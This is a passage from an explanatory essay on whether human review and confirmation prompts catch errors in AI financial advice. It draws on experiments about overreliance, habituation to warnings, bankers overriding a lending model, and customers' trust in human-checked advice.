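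When the AI was wrong, people using the comparison designs removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and found the right one 8% of the time. With designs that forced people to think, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay to a button. The statement of confidence made no detectable difference either.

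Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about as often when the design forced them to think (57%) as when it didn't (56%). Since forced thought helped when the AI was wrong, it must have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. That is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the difference, but it suggests that thinking led some people to reject good advice.

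*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) examined this trade-off. In the study, 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus. One group saw the ordinary advice, and the other three saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in an "implicit" form that left people to work out the answer from the guidance.

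The three measures reduced overreliance, but generally by reducing all reliance, including reliance on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The implicit answer made people better at trusting their own judgment when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice.

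Highlighting probably had less effect here than in the car experiment because people couldn't easily follow it up. A shopper who sees a red cargo figure can look it up, but a reader who sees a highlighted word in a logical argument doesn't know what to check. Bo and colleagues also point out that the highlights mark the model's uncertainty about individual words, not about the meaning of its answer. A model can give two synonyms similar probabilities even when its answer is correct.

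The experiment's design may also have limited how much these measures could help. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The measures were therefore used only with people who had already thought about the question.

In some conditions of this experiment, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. If a bank asks "Are you sure?", customers who are making a mistake may therefore say yes more confidently than those who are not.

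### Choosing which AI to use

A customer may have to choose between her bank's assistant, a robo-adviser and a general chatbot before she receives any recommendation. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use information about the quality of AI systems. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of which were poor.

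Each system had a score for accuracy and another for the quality of its data, which indicated how well the system would handle new cases. Some participants saw no scores and some saw only accuracy. Another group saw both scores, in a market where most of the systems were poor.

Without accuracy scores, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing the scores helped people avoid poor systems but did not change how often they used AI. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, although it shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

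People who saw both scores still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though they could choose systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason people didn't delegate more.

A published score could therefore help customers choose between assistants without putting them off assistants altogether. But it would only show how well an assistant performs on average. An assistant that gives the right recommendation to 95% of savers is still wrong for someone whose plans are missing from her file, and she cannot tell from the score that she is in the other 5%.

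### What happens when the prompts repeat

These experiments also lasted only one session, while an AI agent may ask a customer for approval several times a week. People pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts are especially prone to this because they nearly always interrupt something harmless, so customers learn that it is safe to press "approve".

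In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) measured habituation to computer security warnings by recording people's brain activity and eye movements over five days. Attention dropped as the warnings were repeated and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment with phone apps, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

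However, familiar warnings can still work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and up to a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often triggered by harmless errors in the site's setup. The figure for Firefox was about a third, so a warning's design probably matters as well as how often it is a false alarm.

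Vicente and Matute's third experiment may show the same problem with AI advice. People made more mistakes on the misleading samples in the second half of the assisted task than in the first, even if they had read the warning at the start. They saw it only once, so they may have forgotten it or come to trust the AI, rather than become used to the warning.

The share of an AI agent's requests that a customer approves is a poor measure of her attention. Suppose an agent proposes 50 payments a month and one of them is wrong. A customer who reads every prompt carefully approves 98% of the payments, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell them apart, the bank would have to check whether each approved the wrong payment.

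Showing fewer confirmation prompts could help customers catch more mistakes. Suppose a bank asks a customer to confirm 50 payments a month, one of which is wrong, and she reads one prompt in ten properly. She has a 10% chance of catching the mistake. Now suppose the bank prompts her only for new payees and unusually large amounts, so she gets five prompts a month and reads half of them properly. If there is an 80% chance that the wrong payment is among those five, her chance of catching it rises to 40%.

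These numbers are invented, and even in this example a fifth of the wrong payments would now go through without any prompt, so the bank would need another check for those. It would also have to find out how much more carefully its customers read when they see fewer prompts, because the argument depends on it.

### Which errors each design could expose

The savings customer's recommendation could be based on a misread figure, an incorrect risk tolerance or a file that omits her plan to buy a flat. The experiments did not use people's own financial records, so the table is a judgment based on what each design would show her.

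| Design | Error it could expose | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated error rate | None in particular | All three |
| Highlighted figure | A misread charge or balance, if the model was unsure of it | A false entry that the model copied correctly |
| Link to the record used | A misread balance or a false risk tolerance | The flat, which no record mentions |
| Explanation | A false assumption, if the explanation states it | Anything the explanation leaves out |
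| Deciding before seeing the advice | The flat, if she thinks about what the money is for | A misread charge |
| Prompt showing amount and destination | A transfer of the wrong sum or to the wrong account | The flat and the false risk tolerance |

Links to a customer's own records may work better than the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Opening a web page about South America takes effort, and the reader has to trust the page. A customer can check "risk tolerance: adventurous" from memory, though "risk score: 7" would be harder to judge.

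A delay on its own is less certain to help. If the app makes her wait 30 seconds, she might remember the flat, or she might look at another app until the button appears. An overnight delay would give her time to mention the plan to someone, but it would also annoy the many customers whose transfers are fine.

If the software doesn't know that a customer plans to buy a flat, the bank could change the confirmation prompt to require the date when she expects to need the money. A box beside "I will not need this money for five years" would be easier to build, but she could tick it out of habit. Entering a date takes a moment's thought and gives the software the fact it lacked. If she enters next April, the assistant can withdraw the recommendation without relying on her to notice that shares are unsuitable for a deposit due in spring.

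This would not protect her from steering. Even if her records were accurate and her date were ten years away, the bank could still be recommending its own expensive fund. The screen would expose that only if it showed what a similar fund costs elsewhere, and a bank that profits from the difference has little reason to add that comparison.

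## Does involving a person prevent bad decisions?

Human review can fail because the employee misses an error in the recommendation. Human consultation can fail for the same reason, or because the adviser doesn't persuade the customer. In experiments, professional reviewers have often failed to improve on the software. Customers follow advice more readily when they know a person helped produce it, but this benefits them only if the advice is good.

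### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without giving enough weight to evidence against it. Suppose someone has falsified the savings customer's file, and an employee sees "risk tolerance: adventurous" next to a recommendation to buy shares. The same file shows that she has kept £20,000 in cash for two years, which is odd for an adventurous investor. But the recommendation fits the label, so the employee approves it.

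Automation bias can be a problem even when the software is good, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. It also cites research on the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers gave AI advice too little weight and so could make worse decisions than the AI alone.

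A useful test of reviewers needs to measure both their detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations they correct, and their wrongful override rate, which is the share of right recommendations they make wrong. Measuring only how often they agree with the software is not enough. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and each changes five. Both agree with the software 95% of the time, but if one corrects the five wrong recommendations and the other changes five right ones, the first removes every error and the second doubles the number of errors.

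In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He concludes that regulators should rely on human monitors only for specific uses where there is proof that they prevent harm.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in the summer of 2023, with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between applicants for a loan or a job, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

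The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in human resources earned money according to how many sums their applicant had solved, and those in banking according to how much their applicant had sent back.

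About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told each AI group which kind it had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Instead, they earned no more than the people who worked without one.

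The generic AI still influenced whom the professionals chose, despite a warning that described its bias exactly. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals therefore followed the AI too little to benefit from its predictions but enough to adopt some of its bias.

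Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also say that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Personal preferences did affect the choices, but no more with either AI than without one, so the fair AI did not give prejudiced reviewers a new way to discriminate.

In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. The professionals followed the generic AI so loosely that they probably discriminated less against women than it would have alone, but their oversight also seems to have made the decisions less accurate.

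The study does not report how often the professionals caught bad recommendations or wrongly overrode good ones, and it used an economic game rather than real loans. The professionals also had no information that the AI lacked, except gender and nationality, which the fair AI ignored. A loan officer who could phone an applicant or read a payslip might do better.

### Bankers who disagreed with a lending model

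Yang and colleagues tested a situation closer to real lending. In September 2021 they asked 27 experienced bankers at a German savings bank to each assess ten old loans from a peer-to-peer lending website, where members of the public lend to one another. The researchers knew which loans the borrowers had repaid. The bankers decided whether to recommend investing in each loan, then saw an AI's risk rating and decided again. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

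Seeing the AI's rating moved the bankers towards it, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's 30% of the time. The bankers were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving bankers the final say did not detectably improve the advice, but Yang and colleagues conclude that it did not compromise quality either.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers caught the AI's mistakes and how often they wrongly overrode it, which the researchers do not report. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so a banker who disagreed with the AI either corrected a mistake or made one. If the bankers changed 30 of every 100 recommendations and the number of correct ones fell by three, they corrected about 13 or 14 mistakes and made 16 or 17. If the AI was right 73% of the time, as it was in a much larger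 test, the bankers caught about half of its mistakes and wrongly overrode just under a quarter of its correct recommendations.

The bankers therefore had some skill at spotting errors. Reversing 30% of the recommendations at random would have caught only 30% of the errors and spoiled 30% of the good advice. But the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so the bankers had many more chances to do harm than good. At these rates, they would reduce total mistakes only if the AI was wrong more than about 31% of the time.

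If the bankers behaved the same way when reviewing software that was wrong 2% of the time, then for every 100 recommendations they would correct one bad one and override about 22 good ones. They would probably interfere less with software that good. The calculation also assumes that the AI was as accurate on these loans as on the larger set, which is uncertain because the researchers had picked a balance of repaid and unpaid loans. Even so, the wrongful override rate can matter more than the detection rate. The earlier cost formula assumed that the reviewer rejected only 2% of good recommendations, which now looks optimistic.

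The bankers were not assessing real borrowers. Loan officers at work have other motives, which a model does not necessarily remove. In a 2013 working paper, the economists Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a bank that based its lending decisions entirely on a score and paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. When an application scored just below the cutoff, officers often changed the details and tried again until it passed. Loans that had needed extra attempts were more likely to default.

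These officers could not override the model, so they changed its inputs. A bank that counted only formal overrides would have missed this. To detect it, the bank would have needed a record of each attempt.

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. That is plausible when a borrower can explain an unusual gap in her income, but the conclusion does not show how often loan officers are right when they disagree with a model.

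### Can a rule that requires a reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and found that they depended on people being able to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they often cannot do. This is partly because reviewers often have many cases and little time, as he told the *Financial Times* in remarks quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

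Green's second objection is that oversight rules can legitimise a flawed system. An agency might hesitate to let software with a high error rate decide who receives a benefit. But if a rule requires an official to approve each decision, the agency can present the same software as safe. The official may catch few of the errors but can be blamed for the rest, so the agency and its supplier have less reason to fix the software.

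Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

His argument is about governments, but a similar problem can arise in consumer services. California's exemption for clinic messages that a professional has reviewed carries this risk if the review is only a glance. A bank could voluntarily create the same problem by advertising that experts check its assistant's advice without measuring how many errors they catch. Public approval of each system would be harder to apply to a bank, which does not answer to voters, but a regulator could still ask for the evidence.

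One reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with several kinds of fairness, including accountability, empathy and protection from discrimination. Someone whose loan application is rejected may want a person to listen to her and explain the decision, even if the decision stays the same. This is a good reason to give her access to a person, but it doesn't justify telling her that the person makes the decision more accurate.

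Another reply is that people can oversee a system without approving each case. According to EDPS (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, organisations can add human judgment during design and monitoring as well as after a decision. Someone who tests the software before launch can prevent an error for every customer, whereas a case reviewer has to catch it each time. This is compatible with Green's proposal, because he objects to relying on reviewers without evidence, not to involving people at all.

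Green's argument is strongest when a firm uses a reviewer to excuse a known defect. It is weaker when the firm has already tested the software and adds a reviewer for cases that depend on facts the software lacks. Walter's test would distinguish these firms because the first would struggle to show that its reviewers prevented the harm.

### Does a banker's involvement help the customer decide?

Yang and colleagues also tested how customers respond when they know a banker took part. In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches of the savings bank. Each customer considered ten of the loans from the first part of the study and had €100 to invest in each. They decided whether to invest, received advice, and decided again. The researchers later paid some customers based on the outcome of one of their decisions.

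The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. One group received the AI's advice, another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and the last received that same banker's advice with no mention of AI. The customers read the advice but did not talk to the banker, so the study tested human review that the customer knows about, not consultation with a person.

On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% when it came from the banker and the AI. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the increase was 15.5 percentage points, with a range of about 6 to 25 points based on the standard error. Customers followed the banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew about the AI.

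The effect was clearest for riskier loans, where the banker's involvement added 21.3 points. For safer loans the estimate was 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

Higher compliance improved results here because seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the AI alone or from the banker and the AI. Involving the banker raised compliance from 68.3% to 79.2%. If customers follow right and wrong advice equally often, that increase raises the share of good decisions from about 57% to 62%. If only three of the ten recommendations had been right, it would have lowered the share from about 43% to 38%.

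Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker. They analysed the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to near-total losses, so customers did not necessarily earn 45% more money on average. For example, if a failed loan paid nothing, changing eight in every 100 decisions from losing the whole €100 to keeping it would produce roughly the same estimate, but the average gain would be only €8 per decision.

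The bank had described the advisers somewhat differently, which might have affected the results. In a 2024 online experiment, the researchers therefore gave everyone the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. The 87 participants analyzed followed the advice 71% of the time when a banker was involved and 65% of the time when one was not. The adjusted difference was 7.1 percentage points and statistically significant.

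Before learning who would advise them, these participants estimated on average that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time and an AI close to 70%, so an expectation of better predictions does not explain why they followed the banker. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable relying on the banker, especially when they were unsure of their own decisions. The researchers measured this feeling with only two survey questions, asked after the decisions, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

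A bank should be careful about printing "checked by one of our advisers" under a recommendation. The phrase could make customers more likely to follow the recommendation even if the adviser missed an error, so the safeguard might increase overreliance.

Customers do not always prefer advice from a person. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" when people had to decide whether to follow advice. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Merkle in which participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. In Greubel and colleagues' own experiment, human advisers were also less persuasive than the chatbot. The AI in Yang and colleagues' experiment produced a rating and a recommendation but could not hold a conversation.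 A chatbot's advice might be persuasive without a banker's involvement.

### When customers can have good advice for free

An adviser cannot help customers who decline advice. For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues worked with a large German brokerage that offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers in 2009. The brokerage emailed the customers first, then phoned those who did not reply. About 5% of them accepted the offer.

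The advice came from software that improves the balance of a portfolio, and it did not favour products that paid the brokerage a high commission. It would have reduced the average share of German stocks in these portfolios from 52% to 31%, making customers less dependent on one country. The researchers' summary, *Good Financial Advice* (2011), reports that most of those who accepted did not follow the recommendations at all. More than a third went against them, buying investments that were not recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep.

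Fewer than 200 of the 8,000 customers followed any of the advice. Those who accepted the offer of advice were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated. Customers whose investments had done worst were among the least likely to accept, although they had more to gain. A bank that relies on customers to ask for an adviser could have the same problem.

Following the advice would also have taken a lot of work, because customers would have had to replace about 75% of their portfolios on average. They already replaced about 70% in a normal year, but a long list of changes may still have put them off. The savings customer would have only one decision to make, so she might be more willing to listen. She would also be more likely to benefit if the bank arranged a short call before a large transfer instead of waiting for her to request one.

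People follow human advisers more often once they are in a meeting with one. In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues found from a bank's records that clients followed 61.8% of advisers' recommendations, most of which were for the bank's own products. These clients had chosen to meet an adviser, so comparing them with the brokerage's customers is not a fair test of people against software. But the result does show that advice does not have to be independent for clients to follow it often.

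Meeting an adviser doesn't guarantee a better investment either. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), researchers sent people posing as ordinary customers to financial advisers. Some presented a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio that an adviser could reasonably have left alone. The advisers still pushed actively managed funds, which usually charge more, and encouraged customers to chase recent high returns. In *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (2017), Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues found that advisers at a large Swiss bank reduced some of their clients' common mistakes, but that clients' share trades performed worse overall.

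None of these studies tested the conversation that would help the savings customer most, in which an adviser with nothing to sell asks what the money is for. She would probably mention the flat, but people may be less open about embarrassing facts. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, participants in one study considered human advisers more competent than AI. But these participants were less willing to tell an adviser about money problems caused by frivolous spending than about those caused by a medical emergency. Someone with gambling debts might therefore tell a chatbot more than she would tell a person.

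### How many people ask for a review afterwards?

Customers rarely challenge decisions, even when they know they have lost something. Few large counts exist, but in US health plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov, customers appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers refused in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers upheld their original decision in 56% of those appeals.

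KFF also examined Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. These insurers often require approval before treatment, and in 2023 they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. This means that insurers at least partly reversed about 96 of every 1,000 refusals and did not reconsider the roughly 883 that nobody appealed.

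The reversal rate cannot show how many of those 883 refusals were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends in missing paperwork. But many other patients probably could have won and never appealed, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system makes few mistakes.

These figures cover refusals by people as well as software, so they are only a rough guide to how customers would respond to bad advice. I expect fewer complaints about advice. An insurer sends a patient a letter when it refuses her treatment, but a customer with an unsuitable fund may not discover the problem for years, and if she loses money, she may blame the market or herself. EDPS also points out that people don't always know that an automated system has made a decision about them, and those who don't know are unlikely to ask for a person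 to review it.

In *Financial inclusion and consumer rights in an AI world*, written for the campaign group Finance Watch, Norwood (2026) wants EU law to extend the right to human review from consumer credit to other financial services. This would help people who want to challenge a decision and currently can't. The insurance figures suggest that most customers would not use the right, so firms would also have to look for unreported errors.

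### How much of the file should a reviewer see?

A reviewer needs to see enough of the customer's file to find the error, but everyone who opens the file could misuse or leak it. The ten reviewers in the earlier example, each checking 40 recommendations a day, would open files 100,000 times over 250 working days. If the bank had a second person check their work, that person would also open some of the same files.

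A reviewer with full access to a customer's file can compare its parts and might notice, for example, that an investor classed as "adventurous" has kept all her money in cash. But the reviewer could also see payments to a therapist, a trade union or a divorce lawyer, most of which have nothing to do with the recommendation.

The bank could hide sensitive details, such as the names of businesses the customer has paid, before an employee reviews the advice. To check the advice to move £15,000, the employee might need only the customer's balances, income, regular spending, stated goals and risk tolerance, with a record of when anyone changed them. But the bank has to decide which details matter before anyone has found the error. A payment to a mortgage broker last month might be the only sign that another customer plans to buy a flat, and hiding the broker's name would remove it.

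Redaction can also make reviewers more likely to agree with the software. If the bank shows a reviewer only the facts that the software used, the reviewer can check the software's reasoning but won't see other facts that might contradict its recommendation. As a compromise, the bank could start with a redacted file and let the reviewer open more sections after recording a reason. Most files would stay mostly redacted, and the bank could investigate an employee who opened unusually many sections.

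The customer could instead take the recommendation to her own adviser. She would decide what to share and could explain what the records leave out. The adviser might already know about the flat. But she would usually have to pay for this, and few people have an adviser to ask. Her adviser also could not see how the bank's software produced the recommendation, and might earn a commission on a rival product.

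| Who checks | Errors they could find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with the full file | Misread figures, and entries that conflict with other records | Sees many private details that are irrelevant |
| Employee with a redacted file | Mistakes in the details that remain | May lose the clue that matters |
| Customer's own adviser | Unrecorded plans, and errors in whatever she shares | Costs money, and cannot inspect the software |

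This comparison is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Researchers could test it by planting the same errors in full and redacted versions of invented files and counting how many reviewers found them in each version.

A bank could find some errors in its assistant's recommendations without using customers' private files. It could test the assistant on invented clients, as Ross and Lo did with several models. Staff could change one fact at a time, such as the date when the client needs the money, and see whether the recommendation changed. These tests would reveal a fault that affects many customers, but not a false entry in a particular customer's file.

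### What a useful review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to do more than read the recommendation. The bankers in Yang and colleagues' study judged ten loans twice each in about ten minutes, or about 30 seconds per judgment. The study did not test whether more time would have helped, but 30 seconds is too short to phone a customer or trace a suspicious entry. A bank that wants its employees to do these things has to set lower targets.

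Extra time helps reviewers little unless they have information the software lacks. The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little more information than their AI did. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards thought they contributed by judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no way to do this. Making a judgment before seeing the software's answer may not be enough, since Yang and colleagues' bankers did so and their final judgments were still no more accurate than the AI's.

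Reviewers must have the authority to change the result and be able to use it without harming their own position. The professionals in the interviews saw themselves as representatives of their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and put its interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An employee with a sales target may have the formal power to stop the £15,000 transfer but lose a bonus by doing so. To avoid this, the bank would have to pay reviewers the same whether they approve or reject a recommendation.

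Finally, reviewers need to find out whether they were right. Gaudeul and colleagues' interviewees complained that they received no feedback on their decisions or the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. In lending or investment, the outcome may take years to appear, and a good decision can still lose money. A bank could provide faster feedback by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. It should also include invented cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
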